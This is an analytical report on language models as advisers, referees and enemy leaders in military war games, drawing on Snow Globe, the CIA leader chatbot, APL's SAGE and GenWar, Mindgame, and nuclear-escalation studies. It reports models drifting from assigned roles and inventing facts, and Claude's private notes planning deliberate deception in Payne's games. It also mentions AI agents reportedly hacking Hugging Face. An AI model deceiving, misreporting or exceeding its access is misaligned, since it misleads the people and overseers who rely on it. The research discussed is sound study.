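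An earlier trial session had gone less smoothly. It used the small model Mistral 7B, and some participants became frustrated when the model could not look up current events. The organisers had also tailored an assistant to each participant's stated preferences, but the assistants behaved much alike. For the April game, they switched to the much larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide with sample prompts, and let players choose from six ready-made personas.

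| Adviser | Disposition |
|---|---|
| Pacifist | Recommends the mildest response available |
| Aggressor | Recommends the most forceful response available |
| Tactician | Deals with the problem at hand and near-term results |
| Strategist | Looks at wider challenges and distant results |
| Detail Oriented | Gives specific, detailed plans |
| Big Picture | Emphasises overall goals and priorities |

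The Aggressor advised the players and was not their enemy. It had a hostile temperament without a hostile goal.

When one player asked the Aggressor for military options, it produced a detailed list of aggressive strategies. This is weak evidence that the persona shaped the answer, because GPT-4o might have given a similar list to anyone who asked for one. The Tactician's answer to a question about Ukraine is better evidence. The player had not requested a short-term view, and the Tactician discussed both the short and long term but emphasized Ukraine's immediate role.

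In the survey after the exercise, players rated it 4.25 out of 5 on average, and all respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said that the assistants had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said that an assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Half thought that their assistant could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral.

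Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so not all six players can have answered those questions. Four respondents would fit every figure, including the average rating if people gave whole numbers, and "three-quarters" would then mean three people. Brennan and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and a survey this small may justify running another game but supports little else.

The survey also measured opinions rather than the quality of the strategies. Nobody played the same scenario without an assistant, and Brennan and colleagues do not report whether players with the Aggressor chose force more often, which is what a planner would most want to know before adding such an adviser to a staff. The chat logs give some reason for concern, because players were generally receptive to the recommendations and only one, who had far more experience writing prompts than the others, asked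 an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

Brennan and colleagues see considerable value in letting people choose the kind of advice they get. In a game, this makes the adviser's bias obvious to the player who picked it, but it also lets a player who already favours force choose an adviser that will agree. A simple remedy is to use Snow Globe's team structure to give the same player both the Aggressor and the Pacifist, and record which advice the player follows.

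### An aggressive character that prefers to talk

An adviser called the Aggressor is useful only if it stays aggressive, but in testing, Mistral 7B's responses often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted the assigned persona. Brennan and colleagues saw the same problem to a lesser degree in GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, but give no counts for either model.

The drift could mislead a player more than an openly cautious adviser would. Suppose a player consults the Aggressor to hear the strongest case for a strike, and it recommends talks. The player may conclude that even a hard-liner sees no good military option, when the model has merely stopped playing its role.

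Brennan and colleagues suggest that better prompts could reduce the drift. They also found that larger models often captured a persona's nuances more faithfully, though size may not fully explain this, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B were also trained differently. Tests of models playing villains examine one possible cause, the safety training that developers add. An intelligence agency also faces a trade-off, because Mistral 7B could run on a gaming laptop without sending anything to an outside company, while the models that kept to their roles better needed more computing power or an outside provider.

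Other experiments did not find the same lean towards diplomacy. Elbaum and Panter, reviewing earlier work, describe simulations in which every model escalated at first and none de-escalated during the game. They also note large differences between models, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Designers therefore have to test the particular model they plan to use, and cannot correct for a diplomatic lean by making every persona a little more aggressive. The models in the Snow Globe trials are now several generations old.

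### When invention helps a game

Language models sometimes generate plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Hogan and Brennen argue that a model that did not hallucinate "would create more problems than it solves" in an open-ended game. Someone has to invent what Tyriana's leaders do next, because it cannot be looked up. Brennan and colleagues make the same argument, and call the ability to introduce new events and work out their consequences "hallucination with purpose". In the April game, GPT-4o needed only a little background to produce plausible accounts of the fictional countries' politics.

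The argument is right about fiction but uses the word too broadly. A model that makes up a defection in Tyriana misleads nobody, because the players know that Tyriana does not exist. A novelist can invent a war and still be reliable about real ones, and in principle a model could also be strict about facts and still invent events on request. The best defence of Hogan and Brennen's view is the practical one that the same process generates both fiction and factual claims, and the models they used had no dependable way to keep them apart.

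In the April game, the assistants mixed the fictional scenario with real-world context, and all the respondents thought the assistants seemed accurate. When one answer covers both an invented country's rivalries and a real country's army, a player can't easily tell which statements to check. The AI Russia's false SOLAS citation was one such statement that needed checking.

Snow Globe's running history can make such mistakes worse. Once the control has written a false fact into its narrative, later prompts include it, and both sides may plan around it. In a game about a real country, a wrong missile range in the first turn could distort every later turn. Keeping earlier facts is helpful when the country is imaginary, because invented events such as the defection in Tyriana should remain true as the game continues.

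Hogan and Brennen admit that poor adjudication often departs from the players' stated plans, usually because the referee model has hallucinated new ones. This defeats the purpose of having human players. If Blue orders a blockade and the narrative has Blue landing troops, the players face the consequences of a decision they never made.

A plausible ruling may still be arbitrary. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, tested how consistently two recent models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refereed 378 player actions from nine games. The referee set the number that a die roll had to reach for each action to succeed. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and had each model rule on every action again. When the models could choose the number freely, 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes changed, compared with 3 to 6 percent when they started from a rulebook's number and could adjust it.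 The test measured consistency, so it does not show that the rulebook was right.

Snow Globe's control, or referee, has no rulebook number to base its rulings on. The designers want varied results because real crises depend on small details that no scenario includes, and they recommend running a game many times to see the range of possible outcomes. Some of that range will come from the referee's inconsistency. Repeated runs make sense for a fully automated game that takes a minute, but officers usually play a game only once. They may draw a lesson from an outcome that the same referee would have reversed on a second try.

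A persuasive player can exploit a free-form referee too. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees for a tabletop role-playing game. The paper's measure of faulty rulings averaged 3.63 percent when players described their actions neutrally and 17.05 percent when they added false but logical-sounding reasons. In a war game, a player might claim that a storm has grounded the enemy's aircraft, and an AI adviser could help word the claim convincingly.

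These failures suggest letting the model invent motives, rumours and surprises, while people or a fixed database supply weapon ranges, treaties and the players' orders. The game master should mark which events the model made up, so that nobody mistakes them for intelligence after the game.

### The chatbot that answers as a president

According to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the CIA spent about two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised it as an application the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply. Neither that report nor the *Studies in Intelligence* article connects the chatbot with Snow Globe.

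The chatbot helps with one of the CIA's older jobs, predicting how foreign leaders will behave. Analysts write profiles of leaders from public information and intelligence that spies collect. With the chatbot, an analyst can ask about situations that a profile does not cover, such as how a prime minister might react to a particular offer. Unlike the Russia in NSI's game, the simulated leader is not necessarily hostile, and the report does not describe analysts playing against it.

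The newspaper report lists the sources of the profiles but does not expressly say that the chatbot uses them. Futurism goes further, describing models "trained on similar intelligence and information". The CIA may have trained a model on secret material, inserted profiles into a prompt, or done something else. The method affects how easily the tool can be kept current, since an analyst can correct a prompt in minutes.

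In *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, Nover points out that the agency also did not disclose the underlying technology, whether contractors helped, or how it protects the conversations. The report does not name the leaders or give any measure of accuracy. More recent news has not filled these gaps. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers a speech in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, counted more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, but its account of the speech does not mention the leader chatbot.

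Made-up answers are a bigger risk here than in Snow Globe, because the model imitates a real leader. For example, an analyst might ask a simulated president about a ceasefire and be told that his generals have already advised against it. The model may have made this up, but it reads like an admission by the president himself. Fortune (2024) reported that Mulchandani thought people should treat models that hallucinate as a "crazy, drunk friend". An analyst who follows that advice would treat the reply as an idea to investigate and look elsewhere for evidence about the generals.

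The CIA could test this tool against real events, which designers of an imaginary war can't do, because real leaders respond to sanctions, offers and insults all the time. Analysts could record the chatbot's predictions before each decision and compare them with what the leader did, and with the predictions of colleagues who had only the written profile. If the agency has run such a test, it has not published the results.

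## AI opponents for planners and officer schools

Military planners and officer schools often need an enemy that is available at any time and responds to what they do. This is a more basic need than that of an intelligence analyst, who questions a simulated president to learn what the real one might do. Three American systems provide such an enemy. APL's Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE) uses chatbots to play politicians and generals, while its GenWar system connects a chatbot to a simulation of weapons and vehicles. The Marine Corps University's "Mindgame" tournament uses an opponent with no character.

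### Chatbots in every seat

In its simplest form, SAGE simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council. One person plays a participant, chatbots play the others, and they debate a course of action. Breaking Defense reports that chatbots can also play the human player's staff, the agencies that carry out decisions, foreign governments, enemy leaders and the arbiter. In August 2025 SAGE was entering beta testing, with former senior Pentagon officials among the testers.

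SAGE is played entirely in words, so it can represent things that a combat simulation leaves out, such as an insulting offer or a divided cabinet. Like Snow Globe, it has no outside check on rulings when a chatbot also acts as the arbiter. If Red fires a missile at a base that is out of range, the arbiter may count a hit.

Breaking Defense does not describe how APL writes its enemy leaders, so SAGE's characters can't be compared with the detailed instructions NSI gave its AI Russia.

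### A simulation that rejects impossible orders

GenWar puts a separate program, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), between the chatbot and the result. AFSIM is government-owned and models how weapons and vehicles perform in a fight. A team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up a scenario in it. Kelly Diaz, who manages the GenWar programme at APL, took a week of AFSIM training and said she "still can't do anything in it".

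A commander using GenWar types orders in plain English. A language model translates them into inputs for AFSIM, which calculates what happens. The language model may still invent things. Andrew Mara, APL's head of national security analysis, gave the example of a chatbot announcing, "I landed 16 aircraft on the moon." But AFSIM rejects inputs that make no physical sense.

A language model can also play the enemy. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a test scenario with two Blue players and one Red, any of whom could be a person or a model. The players decided how to move troops and use technology. The laboratory reports that it can have a new scenario running in less than two weeks.

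The physics check catches only orders that are physically impossible. It would not have caught the mistake when NSI's AI Russia offered gas to Poland, which buys none from Russia. AFSIM would also run an attack that no government would order, as long as it was physically possible. The chatbot can also mistranslate a player's orders. If a player tells the destroyers to protect the carrier and the chatbot sends them ahead to attack, the simulation will run the wrong order, so players should see the translated orders before the turn begins.

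GenWar's tabletop exercise tool also creates AI advisers and enemy leaders, so a game could combine a character with the physics check. Kevin Mather, who heads APL's GenWar laboratory, said in a Defense News interview published by the Army Times that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions". He spoke of "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster, which seems to be a rough description rather than a measurement.

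### An opponent without a character

The Marine Corps University scheduled Mindgame, a tournament in which service members play against AI, to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. According to the official announcement, the AI is "not a scripted computer opponent" (quoted in Harper, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, 2026). Players face it online in two scenarios, a battle between carrier strike groups and a fight with drone swarms (MeriTalk, *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI*, 2026). The tournament runs on a commercial computer war game that the Marine Corps has used since 2020 to study what forces it needs (Marine Corps Gazette, *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition*, 2021).

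The opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company started by Tuomas Sandholm, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sandholm had built Libratus, a poker program, and wanted to apply its methods to other problems in which each side has hidden information. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the company a $10 million contract to investigate using these methods in military simulations.

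The Mindgame announcement mentions only "computational game-theory techniques". A US research call, reproduced by G2Xchange, is more specific about what such methods can do for military planning. The call is for programs that find approximate Nash equilibria in games with hidden information that are zero-sum, meaning Red's gain is always Blue's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

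For example, suppose a Red strike can approach Blue's carrier from the north or the south, and Blue only has enough patrol aircraft to watch one side. The table gives Red's chance of getting through.

| Red's route (invented figures) | Blue watches north | Blue watches south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 80% |
| South | 60% | 40% |

If Red always takes the same route, Blue will learn to watch it, and Red's chance will fall to 20 percent in the north or 40 percent in the south. Red does best by choosing at random, going north one time in four. Its chance is then 50 percent whichever side Blue watches (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60, or 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40). Blue does best by watching each side half the time, which holds Red to 50 percent on either route.

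An opponent of this kind has no script for an officer to learn. A player who has recorded its last hundred attacks will know that it usually comes from the south, but cannot use this to reduce its chance of winning below 50 percent. Mindgame's opponent has a hostile goal and acts on it, but has no temperament. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it is a language model, so it should not refuse to sink a ship or suggest peace talks halfway through the battle.

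It would also represent any particular enemy poorly. A real navy might favour the northern route because its admirals trained there, and a good Blue commander would exploit that habit. Players can't practise this against an opponent that has no habits.

A zero-sum game also has no outcome that both sides want to avoid. In NSI's crisis, Russia and NATO each had reasons to avoid open war, which gave threats and offers a purpose. Treating a conflict as zero-sum is reasonable when two fleets are already shooting at each other, but it would be a bad simplification for a game about whether to start fighting.

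No results had appeared by 4 December 2026, three days after play was due to begin. The final scores may provide little evidence about training. Contestants must play at least five games in each scenario, but only their five best scores in each count. Someone who plays the carrier battle thirty times can therefore discard the worst twenty-five, so the ranking will reward persistence and risky plans as well as skill.

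Players can also discuss their game data with a language model after each game, so any improvement might come from these discussions rather than the opponent. The university could learn more by offering the discussions to only half the players and testing everyone against an unfamiliar human Red before and after the tournament.

### War-game data from China

Chinese researchers have much larger records of contests between people and AI. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from MiaoSuan, a platform where people and AI programs compete in simulated battles. The platform has stored more than 400,000 battles, involving tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI agents.

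Yin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences turned some of these records into a test for language models. On questions about the battlefield situation, human volunteers scored 79.9 and the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. The gap was widest for analysing complex situations, where people scored 85.9 and no model scored above 37.5. The models are at least a year and a half old, so newer ones may do much better.

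Another part of the test contains 420 questions about an opponent's attitudes to risk and reward. A Red commander also needs to judge these attitudes, but that is different from playing the opponent. The test is therefore not evidence of a Chinese model that plays the United States.

Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, write that the Chinese armed forces have worked on AI in war games since 2017. They list its aims as improving training and testing how AI could support commanders. A simulated American commander would obviously be useful for those aims, but this does not establish that China has built one.

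### The argument from access and scale

Much of the case for AI opponents is that human ones are hard to assemble. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a typical analytical game for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It is hard to get an American general to attend for a day, and much harder to find a player with connections to the Chinese or Russian government. With AI, every student at an officer school could fight an enemy that follows foreign doctrine. One of the article's three authors leads federal government work at Scale AI, an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

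The article also argues that designers spend a great deal of time on a game's opening situation and tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, so that war follows whatever the players do. If scenarios were quick and easy to write, a team could write several openings and find out which conclusions depend on a particular one.

Players can also rewind an AI game to an earlier turn. Diaz describes players who choose a move, hear from an expert that it was unrealistic, and replay the turn. A human Red would remember Blue's first attempt, but a model can be restored to its earlier state, so Blue could compare two plans without the first affecting how Red responds to the second.

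Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, worry more about predictability. They argue that officers who get to know an exercise's design may learn how to succeed within it rather than how to respond to an enemy who thinks. They propose keeping standard training for the basics and adding opponents that adapt. The concern is sensible, but a language model can be predictable too. The attachés who faced NSI's AI Russia felt that it kept up the same pressure whatever they did.

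The case for running many games is strongest for rare events. SAGE can play against itself hundreds of times in a few days. If the model makes an unusual move in one game out of a hundred, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* games is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent for ten games and 95 percent for three hundred. A war college that runs one large game a year would probably never see it.

But those three hundred games all come from the same model. A move the model never makes won't appear in any number of runs, and "one in a hundred" describes the model's behavior rather than the odds in a real war. Using several models and several opening situations would widen the search, while more runs would mostly give a more precise picture of one model. Benjamin Jensen, who co-wrote the CSIS article, is wary of how people will use the results. In the Army Times article on GenWar, he told Defense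 News that strategic analysis could be reduced to "Here is what an LLM said", and that most commonly used models haven't been tested enough on strategy and statecraft.

Experience at the US Naval War College also casts doubt on the promised savings. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. The college used AI tools to help analyse the game and a detailed simulation to help adjudicate the fighting. Both needed more computing power, staff and space. The simulation was also poorly suited to turn-based play because it created demand for almost continuous adjudication.

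Neither tool played the enemy, and Global 21 was the largest game in the college's history, so a game may still take little work when an officer practises alone with SAGE. But GenWar also depends on a detailed simulation, so attaching it to a big exercise could add work.

### What the schools have measured

The two US Army colleges that have written about their AI games, and the German planning office where Weller and colleagues work, report how fast the games went, how many ideas the players had and what the organisers thought. None of them reports whether officers make better decisions after practising against an AI enemy.

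The most impressive figures come from the Army's Command and General Staff College, where two groups of 16 officers used AI to complete nine turns in less than three hours on 12 November 2025. Groups working by hand completed two at most. Small Wars Journal also reports that the officers with AI found "40% more risks and branches", a branch being an alternative plan in case events change. The article does not explain how these were counted or whether the groups were otherwise comparable. Instructors and students from the college wrote it, and they want AI to become the default for its planning exercises.

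The article also claims that the nine turns were equivalent to 900 played by hand, because the AI ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. Those trials show how widely the results of the same orders can vary with luck, but they don't replace extra turns, because the officers still made only nine turns' worth of decisions.

The college's best example of a benefit is a small one from the sixth turn, when the model predicted that a staging base would run short of fuel, which the supply officers had missed. This was valuable, but it came from careful bookkeeping, which a model could have done without playing an enemy.

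Students at the Army War College played both sides in Pacific Strategy, a game that covered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over three days. Language models helped the faculty judge moves and write intelligence reports. In September 2025, faculty members called the results "universally positive" in the college's online journal, War Room, but gave no measurements.

The faculty loaded course material into the model but did not tell it how to judge the students' plans. It weighed risk against decisiveness and considered the combined use of different kinds of forces and work with allies, criteria that broadly matched the curriculum. A student might therefore win by writing a plan in the language of the course, which is close to the problem of officers following a script that Garinet and Murphy want AI to solve.

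Access was also harder than advocates suggest. The government's AI tool kept freezing and losing information, so the groups switched to commercial systems, often on instructors' personal subscriptions. The college wants a game that works for 400 students in 24 seminars, which would require a secure system that can handle them all.

Weller and colleagues built an AI enemy, starting at a NATO hackathon in 2024. In their game, a single player defends the Baltic states for ten rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo plays the aggressor. Each round, it chooses three cards that represent military, cyber or political actions, and it must justify each choice. The player can describe the enemy's character in advance, for example as "aggressive" or "cooperative". The team preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo to the more advanced GPT-4 because it was more consistent and had fewer restrictions on military questions.

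The resulting enemy was simplistic. It chose military and aggressive cards too often, even when the prompt or the situation called for something subtler, though Weller and colleagues do not say how often. Brennan and colleagues had seen GPT-3.5 drift towards diplomacy in Snow Globe's open-ended games, so whether a model leans towards aggression or diplomacy seems to depend partly on the game.

Weller and colleagues suspect that their cards and scoring encouraged attacks. For games with a fixed list of moves, they recommend reinforcement learning instead of a language model. They thought the language model was more useful for jobs such as explaining the rules and writing news reports that hinted at the enemy's moves.

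### Are people too strange to model?

Margo Cohen doubts that language models will ever do the job of a human expert in a matrix game, in which players propose actions and argue why they should work, and a facilitator judges the result. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could copy human decisions would not capture "how weird people are".

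Cohen says that people come to a game with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players. They forget things in patterns that nobody understands well enough to reproduce, and even the best-informed expert draws on far less information than a language model. People also play with survival in mind, whereas a model tries to reach the goal it was set. Cohen doubts that a model would keep secrets, and cites the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

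A grudge against the facilitator makes a player more human, but it does not make an American analyst more like a Russian general. Designers can partly address the objection about secrecy by withholding documents, since a model cannot reveal one it never received. The objection about knowledge is harder to answer than these two. A designer can leave a missile's range out of the briefing, but the model may have learned it in training and plan around it anyway. The enemy could then escape the confusion and bad information that the game is about.

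APL has a different purpose. Mara wants to use AI games to explore more alternatives than people could alone and to find strange outliers, which people then examine. "The goal isn't to find 'the answer,'" he told Breaking Defense in August 2025, more than a year before Cohen's essay. Weller and colleagues support this approach with an argument from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy. He argued that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however carefully they analyse a problem. A model can produce ideas missing from such a list even if it doesn't resemble the enemy.

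Cohen and Mara disagree less than they first appear to. Cohen writes that professional war games are less about the outcome than about how the players got there, and Mara doesn't want to treat the outcome as a prediction either. Mara's reply is convincing for a planner looking for neglected options, provided that someone who knows the enemy checks whether that enemy would consider the move. It is much less convincing for an officer who has to learn when a frightened or humiliated opponent will lash out, because even three hundred games won't teach this if fear and humiliation are missing from the model's play.

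## Whether a hostile character or a hostile goal changes how a model plays

Describing a character as "proud" or "vindictive" in an operational prompt may not change what the model does. In an early test, describing players as pacifists or sociopaths made no measurable difference to their decisions. Later games suggest that the enemy's goal, and the rules for reaching it, can lead an otherwise restrained model to use nuclear weapons.

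### Pacifists and sociopaths who chose alike

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The players acted as US deputy cabinet officials during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first of two moves, they recommended when the ships could open fire and how much control to give a new AI weapon system. In the second move, the weapon had malfunctioned and killed Chinese militia crew, and the players chose a response. The two moves offered 21 actions in all, and a team could choose several.

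GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately from the experts. In each run, a single model wrote a conversation among six imaginary players and then filled in the team's choices. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely by this measure.

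Lamparth and colleagues then described all six players on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". No action became significantly more or less common in either move, whichever model was playing. Changing the players' ages, genders and professions had no significant effect either.

If the same were true of an AI Red, officers would read threats from a vindictive leader but face the same moves that a mild one would make. A planner who tested a plan against a reckless leader and a cautious one would also get similar outcomes, and might wrongly conclude that the plan works whoever leads the enemy.

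Apart from the age of the models, several features of the study are reasons not to apply the result directly to Red. The traits belonged to the imaginary players, not to the officials they played. A pacifist playing a deputy defence secretary might well recommend what a deputy defence secretary would, whereas an AI Red normally receives its leader's character directly. The prompt also asked the model to imitate human behaviour as accurately as possible, which may have made every team play more like typical experts. The imaginary players rarely disagreed with one another, even when the instructions called for discussion.

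With 80 games per version, the test could also easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 percentage points in how often teams chose an action. A modest effect is therefore possible, though replacing pacifists with sociopaths ought to have a large one.

The President's orders had more effect than the players' personalities, including "aggressive sociopath", which did not change the models' choices. The briefing listed three priorities, none of them a hostile goal, in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without this list. With it, GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to let the ships fire on nearby Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 was 24 points less likely to choose "Hold fire unless fired upon". Choices in the second move did not change significantly. The shift toward firing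 is strange because the list includes avoiding escalation, but a model that puts American lives first may decide to shoot early.

The hawks in Snow Globe went to war far more often than the doves, but the hawk's description included a goal as well as a temperament, so this result does not contradict the finding.

Results from a game that doesn't involve war suggest that character alone can matter, though not always in the expected direction. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had language models play Port of Mars, in which a group must keep a shared settlement on Mars alive. Each player had a social disposition on a scale from competitive to generous, and the experimenters varied which player led the group. Groups survived less often as the leader became more generous, so a designer who expected a "cooperative" leader to produce a cooperative outcome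 would have been wrong. The most competitive leader's comments did not always match its actions.

### Two leaders with fixed characters

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, gave newer models much more detailed characters and far more dangerous options. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

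President Alpha is young, cautious and intellectual, and worries about looking weak. Premier Beta is experienced, dramatic and unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and Beta has a much larger army.

Every turn had three stages:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the crisis, its own judgement and the opponent's honesty.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
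3. **Decision.** It issued a signal, which declared what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could be different. It also had to explain how the action fitted its forecast.

Each leader went through these stages without seeing the other's choice for that turn. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne's program gave each action a score, from -95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

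The games did not isolate the effect of character, because Alpha's president was cautious, had the stronger nuclear force and was the aggressor in every game. If he escalated more than Beta's president, the cause could be his temperament, his weapons or his role.

Some of what looks like Gemini's personality may come from Premier Beta, a character it played. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it treated its unpredictability as a weapon, writing for example, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." But Beta's profile already described him as unpredictable and gave him a decision style of "Intuitive with bravado". When Claude played Beta against a copy of itself, it also wrote that its "unpredictable reputation" would keep the enemy guessing.

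Gemini took up the unpredictable part of the role most often, describing unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Payne also found that each model kept its distinctive way of playing whichever leader it was. That suggests the assigned character affected the models' language more than their moves. However, he was checking whether the models were simply copying the Cold War, and did not vary temperament while holding everything else constant.

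### How often the games went nuclear

Of the 21 games, 20 (95 percent) reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. Sixteen (76 percent) reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, in which a leader threatens the other side's cities. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games. Panda and Reddie mistakenly write that at least one side did so in 95 percent.

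The models differed a good deal. Each appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure is the share of games that reached a certain level of escalation. The share in which a leader deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may be lower. Payne counts every action scored at 450 or more as tactical use, but two of those actions are only threats. Claude explained one such choice as a way of "staying below actual nuclear use". The program also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning a nuclear-level action into a more severe one by accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen something less extreme, whereas Gemini chose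 its one all-out war deliberately.

Even with that allowance, the models were very unwilling to make concessions. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. The models made these choices even though they had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be (Payne 2026, *Shall we play a game?*).

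### What the leaders announced and what they did

Separating signals from actions let Payne measure how often each leader did what it had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. When actions and signals differed, GPT-5.2 usually did less than it had announced and Claude usually did more.

Payne sees a cunning strategy in how Claude played. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, which built trust. It then broke that trust when the stakes were higher, as 70 percent of its middle-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones went beyond what it had announced.

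The comparison may make Claude look more cunning than it was. Payne sorted the turns by the severity of the action, and severe actions tend to exceed their signals even if the mismatches are random, because most possible signals are milder. Sorting by the signal would better test whether Claude used mild announcements to hide attacks. According to an appendix, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn. By then it could already see the action, so a false signal could not fool the opponent on the turn the model sent it and could only affect the model's reputation later.

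However, some of Claude's private explanations describe deliberate deception. In one, it wrote that the enemy probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit that mistake. A similar private note could have helped NSI's game master tell whether the AI playing Russia misquoted a treaty on purpose.

### A deadline, a prize and a set of rules

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. Its median peak score rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one.

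Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure. He suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But he acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario text.

The scenario text was often alarming. In one deadline scenario, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win the whole of a rare mineral deposit. In another, the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike, and the prompt included a warning that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In a third, the leader read that defeat would bring the overthrow of the government and that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about keeping allies or resisting a rising rival.

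Some evidence suggests that the deadline itself mattered. In earlier rounds that did not enforce it, GPT-5.2 backed away from conflict even when the prompt said that survival required a first strike. But enforcing the deadline also gave the game a definite result, because the side with more territory on the last turn, turn 15, won. This makes the deadline hard to separate from a goal, since it sets the point at which restraint stops being useful to a losing model.

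The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the program shifted territory towards the side that had taken the more severe action, and it shifted more when the gap in severity was larger. A lead of five points ended the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only if one side had already reached the tactical level, so reaching that level made later threats more effective. Both armies suffered losses in the fighting, but a concession could not win over an ally, end sanctions or gain time to recover. The models did not see the scores, but they saw territory change hands and could learn from this which actions worked.

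This makes it less surprising that no model conceded. Human players might also have escalated under these rules, but there was no human comparison group. The games show that these models would use nuclear weapons when the rules rewarded escalation and the prompt described backing down as a disaster, but not what they would do in a game where restraint could succeed.

### Ways out until Red had a goal

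Dustin League and William Dawson, who ran the border-dispute games described in War on the Rocks, expected their AI players to escalate, partly because of Payne's results. In the first version, the players set their own agendas, and the crisis went no further than nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but the players held no demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms.

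League and Dawson propose that escalation is "a function of game objectives, not model disposition", but admit that they did too few runs to establish this. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no specified goals at first and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference made their games calmer.

If the players still wrote their own moves in their third version, a list of options is not necessary for nuclear use. The list may still make it more likely, since an option such as "Limited Nuclear Use" shows a model that this move is available. Red also seems to have kept its new weapons when it received its goal, so the goal may have mattered only because Red had the means to pursue it. A fourth version, with the goal but without the new weapons, would help settle this.

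Another of Payne's studies, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, suggests that a list of options does not produce escalation by itself. Its models also chose from a list but almost never escalated. However, they made isolated choices in short scenarios, without an ongoing contest for territory. Payne's differing results make it doubtful that language models have a fixed tendency to escalate.

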